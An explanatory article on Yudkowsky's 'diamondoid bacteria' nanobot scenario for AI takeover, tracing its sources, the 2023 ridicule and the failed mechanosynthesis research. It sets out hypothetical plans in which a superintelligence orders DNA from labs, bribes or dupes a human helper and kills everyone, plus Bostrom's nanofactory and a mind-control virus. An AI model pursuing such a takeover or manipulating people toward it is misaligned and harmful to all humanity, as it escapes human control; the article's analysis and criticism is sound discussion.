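# Public ridicule of nanobot doom scenarios and how AI risk advocates changed their examples

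## What was the nanobot scenario, and what was it meant to show?

The nanobot scenario is a story about how an artificial intelligence could kill everyone. In it, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) invents microscopic machines that copy themselves, spreads them through the air and into people's bodies, and has them kill them all at the same moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told versions of it from the mid-2000s on. Newcomers to the subject nearly always ask how a computer program, which has no hands, could kill anybody, and for years this scenario was the stock reply.

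The nanobot scenario illustrates a more general worry that developers may build a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If that system is capable enough, the result may be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not people die. This argument doesn't specify a weapon, but listeners tend to want one. Yudkowsky's example reached a mass audience in 2023, and journalists, technologists and academic critics mocked it. Many advocates now describe takeovers that use hacking, pathogens, drones, armies and human helpers (existing-means scenarios), or they argue that AI could defeat humanity without saying how (an unstated mechanism). Some of the best-known alternatives are older than the ridicule, which makes it harder to believe that ridicule caused the change.

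### The chain, step by step

The idea for the machines in the story comes from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. He proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules with mechanical precision. He developed the idea in a doctoral thesis at MIT and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, his exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, he maintained that the proposal rests on well-established physical principles.

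Yudkowsky contributed a five-step route from a computer to Drexler's machines. He had drafted it by about 2006 and published it as part of a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

1. The AI works out how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that crumples into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The AI also has to run the problem backwards: pick a job, then find a DNA sequence whose protein would do it.
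2. The AI emails its sequences to commercial laboratories that make DNA or peptides (short protein chains) to order and send them by courier. Some of these firms, Yudkowsky noted, boasted of 72-hour turnaround.
3. The AI pays, blackmails or fools one person into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude "wet" factory, something like a ribosome, which is the part of a living cell that builds proteins to instructions. The AI sends this factory its instructions from outside, perhaps as patterned sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
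5. The crude factory builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week from the moment the AI solved protein folding. His estimate was so short because he was imagining a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, and so could do about nineteen thousand years of thinking in a week.

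Steps two and three use services and weaknesses that already existed when Yudkowsky wrote. The superhuman part is the design work in the first step and the last two, and that part of the chain has a known weakness. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, observed that Drexler favoured starting from soft, biology-like systems, while the nanotechnology theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build hard, diamond-like structures directly. Jones added that it remained unclear how anyone would get from the soft systems to the hard ones. Yudkowsky's chain follows Drexler in starting with proteins, so this unclear transition falls inside his fifth step, which he covers in a single sentence.

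In May 2008 he told the same story as a parable. The fast thinkers in *That Alien Message* are humans who discover that they live inside a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. They talk the aliens into giving them Internet access, solve the alien version of protein folding "over a century or so", send orders to alien laboratories, and find a dupe who will mix the vials in exchange for a cover story and a large sum of stolen money. First-stage nanomachines build a second stage, which builds a third. By then, three days have passed for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. Telling the story from the faster mind's side makes the plan look patient and even a little dull, though it adds nothing to the chemistry.

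In a version from about 2013, the third-stage machines go on to make "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology". Most later critics, however, quote Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, or more) will kill everyone. The scenario, which is part of the second item, keeps the email, the duped helper and the beaker but adds new details at the end. The nanofactory builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and feed on carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. Perhaps they clump together into tiny rockets or jets and ride the jetstream around the planet. They enter human bloodstreams, hide there, and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such an intelligence looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

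Freitas had earlier considered replicators that build themselves almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen and multiply in the atmosphere on solar power. He thought they would be very difficult to make, though possible in theory. Yudkowsky took most of the scenario's components from other people's speculative engineering, but he combined them and came up with the timetable and the name.

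### Why he called it a lower bound

Yudkowsky called the nanobot story his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone if nothing in its goals held it back. It was meant to show the minimum a superintelligence would be capable of, without predicting what it would do. The story is easy to attack as a forecast because it needs many things to go right in a row.

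Yudkowsky argued that engineers can study some machines on paper long before anyone can build them, and that work such as Drexler's had established a minimum for what nanotechnology can physically do. A human writer can use that work to sketch one way to kill everybody. In his view, a superintelligence would find every plan that the human found, and presumably better ones, so its real options are at least as bad as the sketch. He made the same point more humbly in the 2008 chapter. After listing his steps, he wondered whether a faster courier, or some trick with electrical fields and existing biochemistry, would beat them, and answered that he did not know, because "I'm not that smart". He added that if one path is blocked, the AI picks another.

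This is also why Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology rather than a wholly unknown invention. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares concede that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing the inventions of the next hundred years. But scientists have sometimes foreseen a particular invention decades or centuries early, and Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was one of these.

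Yudkowsky offered the nanobot scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so the common objection that an AI would surely do something simpler is consistent with his argument. The objection that nobody could build the nanobots, however clever, does challenge it. If they are impossible, or would take even a superintelligence decades of trial and error, the example sets no lower bound, and only the general claim remains that a much greater intelligence would find some way to win. That claim may well be true, but it needs its own support. *AGI Ruin* does list other dangerous abilities, including breaking into enough computers to build a smarter successor and treating humans as machinery to be manipulated.

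Critics of Yudkowsky's early versions had already raised one damaging objection, asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without a supercomputer the size of a planet. In 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of many proteins from their sequences without a computer anywhere near that size. Yudkowsky remarked in 2022 that one hears less of the objection since then, "for some odd reason". The sarcasm was fair, but AlphaFold 2 bears on only half of the first of the five steps, since predicting the shape of a given protein is easier than designing a set of new proteins that will assemble themselves into a programmable factory. It didn't make the later steps any more plausible.

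Nanotechnology also suited Yudkowsky's argument because it could supply what an AI would need after killing everyone. Plagues and drones can kill people, but they can't keep the power stations running afterwards. In an essay that discusses the line about everyone falling over dead, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, objects that an AI that did this to something like our present society would probably doom itself as well, since both sides of a conflict can lose. Yudkowsky's scenario addresses this objection because he used the nanobots to illustrate how a powerful enough mind could reach overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". In 2008 he had praised molecular nanotechnology chiefly as "rapid infrastructure", a way to make anything quickly out of atoms that lie around everywhere. An AI with that technology, he wrote then, need not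 bother with robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. A writer who replaces nanobots with a pandemic therefore has to explain separately how the AI gets by without people.

### "Diamondoid" and "diamondoid bacteria"

The word "diamondoid", which drew much of the later ridicule, has two meanings. Chemists use it for a family of hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms form rigid cages, like small pieces cut from a diamond crystal. The simplest is adamantane, which has ten carbon atoms. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use the word far more loosely, for any very stiff and strongly bonded material, and some include aluminium oxide, which contains no carbon.

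Yudkowsky appears to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". He had used the word "diamondoid" online as early as 2007, in a discussion unrelated to AI killing people, but the first known use of the whole phrase is in a tweet of 15 September 2021. A search two years later found no use of it in the scholarly literature, and the few results on the open web led back to him. The phrase refers to hypothetical self-replicating machines about the size of bacteria, rather than to actual bacteria. The comparison is part of the argument, because bacteria show that microscopic self-copying machines can exist, and Yudkowsky expected engineered ones to outdo them roughly as aeroplanes outdo birds.

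The phrase worked as shorthand among people who had read Drexler, but it misled others. It sounds like a technical term, so a sceptical reader looks it up, finds only Yudkowsky, and concludes that he made up the whole idea, when he had made up only the name. The field behind the name was tiny, so it was not much help to such a reader. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) mentions a few small non-profit organisations with an explicit interest in the subject and little explicit attention from academia.

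### Telling ridicule apart from other pressures

Long before 2023, people who shared Yudkowsky's worries were asking him to drop the example. In 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science started a thread called *For FAI* on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded (FAI stood for "friendly AI", then the usual term for AI that is safe for humans). The student objected that moving individual atoms means overcoming steep energy barriers, and that building nanotechnology from a few bottles of chemicals seemed about as feasible as assembling Lego by shaking the bin blindfolded. Talk of nanobots also set off "every crackpot alarm I have" and made the student nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. The student thought the example was unnecessary too, since a smarter-than-human AI could take over by manipulating people, rigging elections and killing its enemies.

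Yudkowsky answered the student's objection about physics by pointing to *Nanosystems*. When the student replied that the real concern was how all this looked to outsiders, Yudkowsky said that someone who calls a claim unsupported and is then given the support should say "oops" before moving on to bad publicity. He was right that these are separate complaints. Another participant, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology, then made a sharper technical objection, saying that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build such things went well beyond Drexler's. Yudkowsky did not change the example, and he used it again nine years later in *AGI Ruin* under a more colourful name.

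The thread contains two of three pressures that are easy to confuse. Technical criticism gives reasons why the scenario would not work. Anticipated disbelief is a writer's expectation that readers will find an example absurd, and it can shape a text before anyone has mocked it. Ridicule treats the example as laughable, usually in public, with or without reasons. All three push writers towards tamer examples, so readers can't tell from a tame example alone which of them influenced the writer.

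Yudkowsky sometimes chose examples with his audience in mind. In *AGI Ruin*, his example of a drastic act by which a safe AI might stop everyone else from building a dangerous one was using nanomachines to find and destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he picked it partly because he could truthfully tell anyone it outraged that he did not advocate it. He wrote this in 2022, before the mass mockery, and he was anticipating anger rather than ridicule, but it shows that advocates can tailor an example to a reaction they expect.

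A claim that ridicule changed some writer's examples therefore has to survive four tests.

A text from before 2023 cannot be a response to the jokes of 2023. It could still be a response to earlier doubts, such as the materials scientist's, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

A writer's stated reason for dropping an argument is the most direct evidence of why they dropped it. It is not conclusive, because few people volunteer that they were embarrassed, and they can respectably say instead that a new example is "more realistic."

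The examples in circulation can change because new people who never believed in nanobots join the debate, even if no advocate changes their own. Showing that an advocate switched examples therefore requires comparing what that person wrote before and after the ridicule.

Factors besides ridicule could also explain the change. Some writers may have accepted the chemists' objections, or started to address legislators who had never heard of Drexler. Some had always expected a slower takeover that needed no secret invention. And as AI systems got better at writing code and at biology, hacking and engineered pathogens became easier to picture than they had been in 2008.

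## Who mocked the scenario, and what exactly did they mock?

People mocked Yudkowsky a great deal in 2023, but they mocked his nanobots less often than one might expect. Most mocked his prediction that everyone will die, his willingness to see data centres bombed, or Yudkowsky himself. This matters when judging whether ridicule led advocates to change their examples, because a writer mocked for predicting extinction gains little by replacing the nanobots with a pandemic.

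### How the story reached a mass audience

Yudkowsky told the story on 20 February 2023 in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He covered the emailed DNA, the diamondoid bacteria and the death of everyone in a few sentences, and repeated that an AI smarter than he was might think of a better way.

The hosts took it seriously. Ryan Sean Adams told listeners in his introduction that the conversation had left him shaken, and that he wanted to refute his guest but didn't know enough to try. When Yudkowsky finished the story, Adams said he had a million questions, and his co-host David Hoffman asked how close such an AI was. Neither asked whether anyone could build the bacteria. Hoffman had described their audience as largely futurists, so this was a friendly setting, but it shows that a layman could be frightened by the nanobot story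 in 2023.

The text that reached the most people barely mentioned nanotechnology. On 29 March, Yudkowsky published an op-ed in TIME arguing that a pause in AI development would not be enough and that governments should shut it down entirely. He spent much of it arguing that humanity would get no second attempt. The op-ed, which sites such as Transcend reprinted, has one sentence on the physical means, in which an AI confined to the internet could email DNA strings to laboratories and so "build artificial life forms or bootstrap straight to postbiological molecular manufacturing". That sentence leaves out nearly all of the old five-step chain and uses neither "nanobot" nor "diamondoid". Few readers of a news magazine would have recognised the quotation's last three words as a reference to Drexler.

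*The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a BusinessWorld column published on 9 April 2023, quoted the op-ed's phrase about artificial life forms and explained it as "in effect waging biological warfare on us". The columnist took the argument seriously, but he understood the scenario as a biological attack and did not discuss molecular manufacturing.

Other readers noticed Yudkowsky's conclusion that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die", which he called "the obvious thing that would happen". At the White House press briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the line about everyone dying and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The room laughed. Advocates of AI safety have often recalled that laughter as the moment when official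 Washington treated their concern as a joke. Doocy had not mentioned nanotechnology, though, so the reporters were laughing at the prediction, or perhaps at his deadpan delivery.

On the same day, the podcaster Lex Fridman released a long and courteous interview with Yudkowsky. Podcast Mentions' *#368* (2023) lists Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular nanotechnology famous, among the books discussed. However, Yudkowsky conveyed what it means to face a faster mind by asking Fridman to imagine himself shut in a box on the network of a slow alien civilisation. This scenario, which also appears in the 2008 parable *That Alien Message*, depends on very few claims about chemistry.

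In August, Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. Hotz mainly argued that AI would improve itself more slowly than Yudkowsky feared, and that AIs would fight among themselves rather than unite against humans. Both objections concern an earlier step in the argument than the nanobots, because if Hotz was right, no single AI would get far enough ahead to design any secret weapon.

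### The bombing of data centres

Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement to halt the training of powerful AI. The op-ed's most notorious proposal was that the agreement's members should be willing to destroy an offending data centre from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Some of the resulting abuse came from people who knew the subject well. Under a copy of the op-ed on LessWrong, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter wrote that if the risk of catastrophe is about 1%, "we mostly all agree Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged". At 50% or more, the commenter wrote, everyone should become a "Butlerian Jihadist", after the people in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels who destroy all thinking machines. The insult depended on how likely the catastrophe is rather than on how an AI would cause it.

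Émile Torres, a philosopher who promoted longtermism for about a decade before becoming one of its fiercest critics, was much harsher. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, published on 23 August 2023, Torres criticized a remark that Yudkowsky had made on Twitter soon after the op-ed. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky had answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population. Torres subtracted 40,000, a conservative estimate of such a population, from the 8,054,000,000 people then alive, and concluded that Yudkowsky would accept more than eight billion deaths. Torres also wrote of Yudkowsky's "egomania" and of a "cult-like following".

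*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan, defended the treaty. TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Brennan argued that almost anything one nuclear power does to another affects the risk of nuclear war, and that governments have weighed such risks since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan could not see how anyone would enforce one without some threat of force. Brennan's reply is fair on the treaty but doesn't address the tweet about survivors, and neither side's argument depends on nanobots.

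The op-ed's certainty annoyed people too. The Skeptic magazine article *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* quoted Yudkowsky's claim that universal death is the obvious outcome and asked, "How obvious is our coming collapse?"

### Extinction as a fantasy and a distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a 22-word statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The statement didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, but it still prompted derision throughout the summer.

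The investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week later. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, and wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He argued that only living things, shaped by evolution to fight for survival, have wants. Yudkowsky had answered a similar argument on Bankless. Natural selection "optimised" humans for one thing, passing on genes, and humans ended up wanting ice cream and inventing condoms. Developers also shape AI systems by optimisation, so the systems may also end up with wants that their developers never specified. The analogy addresses Andreessen's claim that a machine can't have goals, but it doesn't show how dangerous those goals would be.

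Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* later summed up his view in much the same way. Fortune (2023) reported on 16 June that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, hoped the public would take the "fantastical stories" of AI doom with a grain of salt. He thought they distracted people from real risks, such as bots posing as humans on social media and chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

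Other critics attacked the motives of the people giving the warnings. Torres (2023) argued in a Salon article, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, that leading figures in AI who talk about extinction aren't really concerned with the fate of actual humans. In October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) sorted the camps in the AI debate by their vocabulary, starting with the "doomsayers" and their "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity".

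Advocates could not have avoided these objections by choosing a different weapon. Andreessen's toaster comparison applies as much to an AI with drones as to one with nanobots, and Gomez would presumably have found an engineered plague just as distracting.

### The people who did laugh at nanobots

SneerClub is a Reddit forum whose members make fun of LessWrong and the movements around it. After the extinction statement, someone who enjoyed the sneering but took AI risk seriously started a thread called *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*. In reply, one commenter asked whether the poster was worried about governments using AI to find and arrest dissidents or automated weapons killing civilians, or about a data centre that turns within hours into a "magical superintelligence" and deletes all life on Earth with "an engineered nano-robotic virus".

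The commenter added the nano-robotic virus, which was not in the statement, apparently from a hazy memory of Yudkowsky's scenario. By mid-2023, opponents could bring up nanobots whether or not the person they were mocking had mentioned them, which limits how much dropping the example protects an advocate.

Some members of the thread also argued seriously. Several complained, as Gomez had, that science-fiction scenarios draw attention away from present harms, and one participant answered that people can "walk & chew gum". Another member said that the most glaring mistake on LessWrong was the belief that an AI could become superintelligent quickly just by thinking hard, since thought can't replace experiment, testing and iteration. A dissenter replied that the AI would be doing the experiments too, only faster. The critic answered that its hardware and its existing model of the outside world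 would still limit it. The dissenter then reported being banned, and the moderators locked the thread as "a worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club".

The critic had a good point, and it is a stronger objection to nanobots than to software. A program can test a change to its own code in seconds, but testing a new molecule requires someone to make it and observe what it does.

Torres made the fullest case against the nanobot scenario in *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, published in Truthdig on 30 June. Torres had until recently found the arguments for an AI catastrophe "somewhat convincing", and said a major reason for the change of mind was that nobody had explained how an AI could kill everyone. The article then quotes three attempts to explain it.

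One scenario comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined an AI that spreads self-replicating devices around the world at a concentration too low to detect. At a set time, nanofactories making nerve gas, or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots", emerge from every square metre of the globe.

The other two come from Yudkowsky. In one, the AI releases a very contagious but harmless cold, which nobody tries hard to stop. Once 80% of humanity has had it, the virus turns out to have altered their brains so that a tone of a certain pitch makes them highly suggestible. Because this wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, Yudkowsky went on to the diamondoid bacteria, and mentioned a calculation that such airborne replicators, or "aerovores", could blot out the sun in about two days.

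Torres asked about the mind-control cold as well as the nanobots, "Does any of this make sense, or does it sound like utter madness?" A scenario based on biology could therefore draw the same scorn from Torres if its details were strange enough.

Torres then considered how a believer might reply. Sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, the believer might say, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal, so our failure to imagine the weapon proves little. Torres answered that once magic is allowed, anything could happen, and the AI might or might not magically destroy us. Torres added that the arguments that an AI would want to destroy us are also human arguments, and may be as wrong as a dog's guesses about its owner.

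Yudkowsky had offered an answer to this on Bankless. It is easy to predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will win, even though nobody can predict its next move. Anyone who could would play as well as it does. A person can therefore be confident about the result without knowing how it will come about.

The chess analogy is a good reply to "anything goes", but it is generous to the AI. Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and we have watched it win. An AI in a data centre starts with no way to handle physical objects, and Torres doubts that it could get one. Yudkowsky told the nanobot story to explain how it could, so he can't use the chess analogy to defend the story if the chemistry doesn't work.

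The other reply Torres considered was about expected value. If a risk is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its badness, even a very unlikely extinction may deserve attention. Torres objected that the same reasoning would give you a reason never to sneeze again if someone warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who demands five dollars and threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe.

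Brennan pointed out that hardly anyone who worries about AI reasons like this. They generally expect powerful AI before 2100, and they don't rest their case on a one-in-a-billion chance. Yudkowsky in particular thinks extinction is close to certain. But Brennan's correction is only about what the worriers believe, and doesn't include the mechanism Torres asked for in the article.

Torres's conclusion that there is "no plausible account" of how an AI could kill everyone goes further than the article's evidence. The article's examples are all exotic, and it doesn't examine a takeover by hacking, ordinary pathogens or human armies. Torres also treats the nanobots as a forecast rather than a lower bound on what an AI could do, though doubt about whether anyone could build them counts against both readings.

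The phrase most often associated with Torres, "patently ridiculous", is harsher than anything in that passage. According to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an investigation by a pseudonymous computational physicist, Torres used it when citing the term "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk. The physicist's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether Torres was calling the bacteria or the whole risk ridiculous. Either way, Torres was using the absurdity of the example as evidence against the larger claim.

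In December 2023, titotal posted another article on the site that hosts SneerClub's archive, introducing it as being about "one of the dumbest and most obviously false claims" Yudkowsky had ever made. The claim concerned the chemical bonds in living things. Yudkowsky thought a designer could build microscopic machines from materials far stronger than proteins, and that these machines would tear through human cells in a way bacteria can't.

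An organic chemist in the comments began with serious corrections, some of them to titotal, and granted that Yudkowsky was partly right about how some proteins hold their shape. Within a few updates, the chemist had recommended a stiff drink, headed a passage "Nanomachines, son", and concluded that "none of that nanomachine drivel makes sense". The chemist argued that everything breaks in real life. A cell survives by constantly shredding its damaged proteins and reusing the parts, and a machine made of stiff, strongly bonded material could not easily do the same. The chemist also complained that nobody had said where the machines would get their energy. That complaint is too strong, because Yudkowsky had said sunlight, though he had not shown that sunlight would be enough.

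### How many were aimed at nanobots?

The table lists the 2023 mockery described above. It leaves out Bankless, Fridman and Hotz, who questioned or argued with Yudkowsky without ridiculing him.

| Date in 2023 | Who | Words | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | White House press room | Laughter at "literally everyone on Earth will die" | Extinction |
| After 29 March | Commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | "deranged" (if the risk is about 1%) | Yudkowsky's proposals |
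| After 29 March | *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* | "How obvious is our coming collapse?" | Certainty of extinction |
| After 30 May | Commenter on *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?* | "an engineered nano-robotic virus" | **Nanobots** |
| June | Marc Andreessen | Comparison of AI to a toaster | Extinction |
| June | Yann LeCun | "preposterously ridiculous" | Extinction |
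| 11 June | Torres, Salon | "What are the tech-bros worried about?" | AI leaders' motives |
| 16 June | Aidan Gomez, in Fortune | "fantastical stories" | Extinction |
| 30 June | Torres, in Truthdig | "utter madness" | **Nanobots**, and a mind-control virus |
| 23 August | Torres, in Truthdig | "egomania" | Military strikes, and Yudkowsky himself |
| By 29 September | Torres, quoted by titotal | "patently ridiculous" | **Nanobots** |
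| October | Schneier on Security | "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity" | Extinction |
| December | Chemist replying to titotal | "none of that nanomachine drivel makes sense" | **Nanobots** |

Four of the thirteen items were about nanobots. Two came from Torres and one each from two anonymous writers, whose audiences had gathered to mock. The speakers with the biggest platforms, in the White House press room and at the head of technology companies, laughed at the idea of extinction. There must be many more jokes of both kinds on social media, so the proportion is only a rough guide. But anyone who claims that public ridicule of nanobots made advocates move away from the example has to explain why they would have responded to the smaller and more obscure part of the ridicule.

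The ridicule may have influenced advocates partly because they read the forums where it appeared. Titotal posted the investigation on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk would see it, and mockery from a chemist may bother them more than laughter from reporters. If so, some of the influence came from technical criticism.

### Mockery before 2023

Only earlier mockery could have influenced the texts that came before the op-ed, and there was plenty of it. Nate Soares told The Spectator that ten or fifteen years earlier, people had considered it "weird" to talk about AI safety. A month before the op-ed, Yudkowsky complained on Bankless of "eminent scientific voices making fun of this possibility" without engaging with the arguments. He cited François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, with whom he had already argued in print. The best-remembered jibe of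 the period came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng made his remark within a year of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had brought the mosquito-like robots to a large readership. But his joke was about people worrying too early, and it didn't use the robots. Torres ridiculed the robots themselves, nine years after the book came out.

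Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, came closer to the nanobot scenario in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in 2016. One of his two groups of objections, the "inside" arguments, dealt with whether a superintelligence could do what people feared. In one of these, he imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, to show that a brilliant mind may be unable to make a much duller creature do anything. The usual reply is that humans as a species do control cats, because they have tools. The nanobot story is a version of this reply, since it explains how the AI gets its tools.

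Cegłowski mentioned nanotechnology in his "outside" arguments, which were about the believers. He suggested that when people in strange robes turn up with an argument you can't refute, you may still reasonably conclude that they belong to a cult. He said that people who accept AI risk tend to accept a set of other beliefs with it, including nanotechnology, uploaded minds and immortality. This way of deciding whom to listen to has some merit, because nobody has time to refute every clever stranger, but it can't show that the strangers are wrong. It does explain well why an example can do damage whatever its scientific merits, as the materials scientist on LessWrong had feared in 2013.

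SneerClub had also mocked LessWrong for years before 2023, though the thread about the nano-robotic virus came too late to have influenced earlier writing. The older mockery gave writers on AI risk good reason to expect disbelief, and Cegłowski's talk gave them a reason to avoid mentioning nanotechnology in particular.

Advocates of nanotechnology had been through something similar two decades earlier. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued that no mechanical "fingers" could control atoms precisely enough to build things one atom at a time, and that enzymes, which do manage precise chemistry, need water and so can't make materials such as diamond. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together mechanically.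 Smalley closed by accusing Drexler of frightening children, and told him that there would be no such monster as the self-replicating nanobot of his dreams. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a nanotechnology industry could use fixed factories and would never need machines that roam about and copy themselves. Runaway replicators were therefore unlikely to eat the living world by accident, which Drexler had called "grey goo" in 1986, although someone might still build them on purpose. Drexler also told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. He gave an engineering reason for changing the design, and he continued to support molecular manufacturing.

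## Was the mockery right about the chemistry, and what follows if it was?

The mockers were right that nobody knows how to build diamondoid bacteria. But the idea had some real science behind it, because a small group of researchers had spent years on the first step. In September 2023, the computational physicist Titotal investigated the phrase and traced what became of their work, a history that is a better guide to the difficulty than any of the jokes.

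Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle informally began the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000, and by 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions. The group wanted to build a nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough for a desktop that would turn simple hydrocarbons such as propane into products with every atom in its planned place. The machine would be built from the same kind of parts it could make, so one nanofactory could build another.

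Their method was diamond mechanosynthesis, in which a tool tip presses a reactive molecule into a chosen place and makes the bond there. Ordinary chemistry relies instead on chance collisions between molecules in a liquid or gas. The group planned to get mechanosynthesis working, then assemble complicated structures under computer control, then run vast numbers of assembly lines side by side, and finally build the factory. According to titotal, they expected to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They had very little money for such a plan. Until 2007, participants donated time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year.

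### Putting down two carbon atoms

As far as titotal could tell, all of the group's listed publications were theoretical or computational. One simulated what sounds like the simplest possible task, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, attaches them, and withdraws without them.

A tool this small can hold its cargo only by forming a chemical bond with it, and must break that bond to let go. Titotal compared the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away. The designers built the tool from diamondoid cages, in the chemists' sense of the word. They replaced the two corner atoms that hold the carbon pair with germanium or silicon, which they hoped would bond to it less strongly and make it easier to release.

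They then calculated the energy of each stage with density functional theory, a standard way of approximating the quantum mechanics of many electrons. Breaking one strong bond takes a few electronvolts. As the tool comes down, the carbon pair bonds to the diamond while still attached to the tool, and the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts, so this step should go smoothly. Withdrawing the tool requires overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts. Titotal didn't think this ruled the method out, since a machine can supply the energy by pulling.

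But the pull strains the bonds on both sides of the carbon pair, and the operator can't choose which ones break. The pair reaches a lower energy by coming back up with the tool than by staying on the diamond. When the researchers simulated the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit the pair in four runs out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. They concluded that one success in five would be enough for a proof of concept, but not for manufacturing.

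A later paper claimed that in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool placed the pair reliably. Titotal found it "very weird and unlikely" that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy state every time, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. A reader suggested that the first calculation may have neglected the atoms' vibrations, which can make the higher-energy state the favoured one. Simulation alone had not settled whether the pair would stay where the tool put it.

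The group also found that, later in the process, two loaded tools tended to fuse into one useless object if they met with their carbon pairs facing each other. A tool could also pull hydrogen atoms off its neighbour and ruin the carbon pair it was carrying. An operator with one tool can avoid both problems by keeping it away from others, but a factory needs millions of tools working close together.

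### The experiment at Nottingham

Only one experimental team joined the project, that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had been a critic. In a 2004 debate with an advocate of molecular nanotechnology, he called even the carbon-pair reaction "practically near-impossible". He asked how anyone would locate one tool with the other, and said that in his own experiments single molecules had stuck to the tip for good, instead of sliding across the surface, more times than he could count. After corresponding with Freitas, he agreed to try, and a British research council funded the work from 2008.

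Moriarty told titotal that his team gave up on diamond after ten months of work produced only a few poorly resolved images. The team used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip that has to end in a suitable arrangement of atoms. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the operator has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there, and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C and cooling. Without a clear image of the surface, an operator can't tell whether two carbon atoms have been left on it.

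The team switched to silicon and did better. They used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch on the surface, which is a kind of mechanosynthesis, but they did not deposit any atoms.

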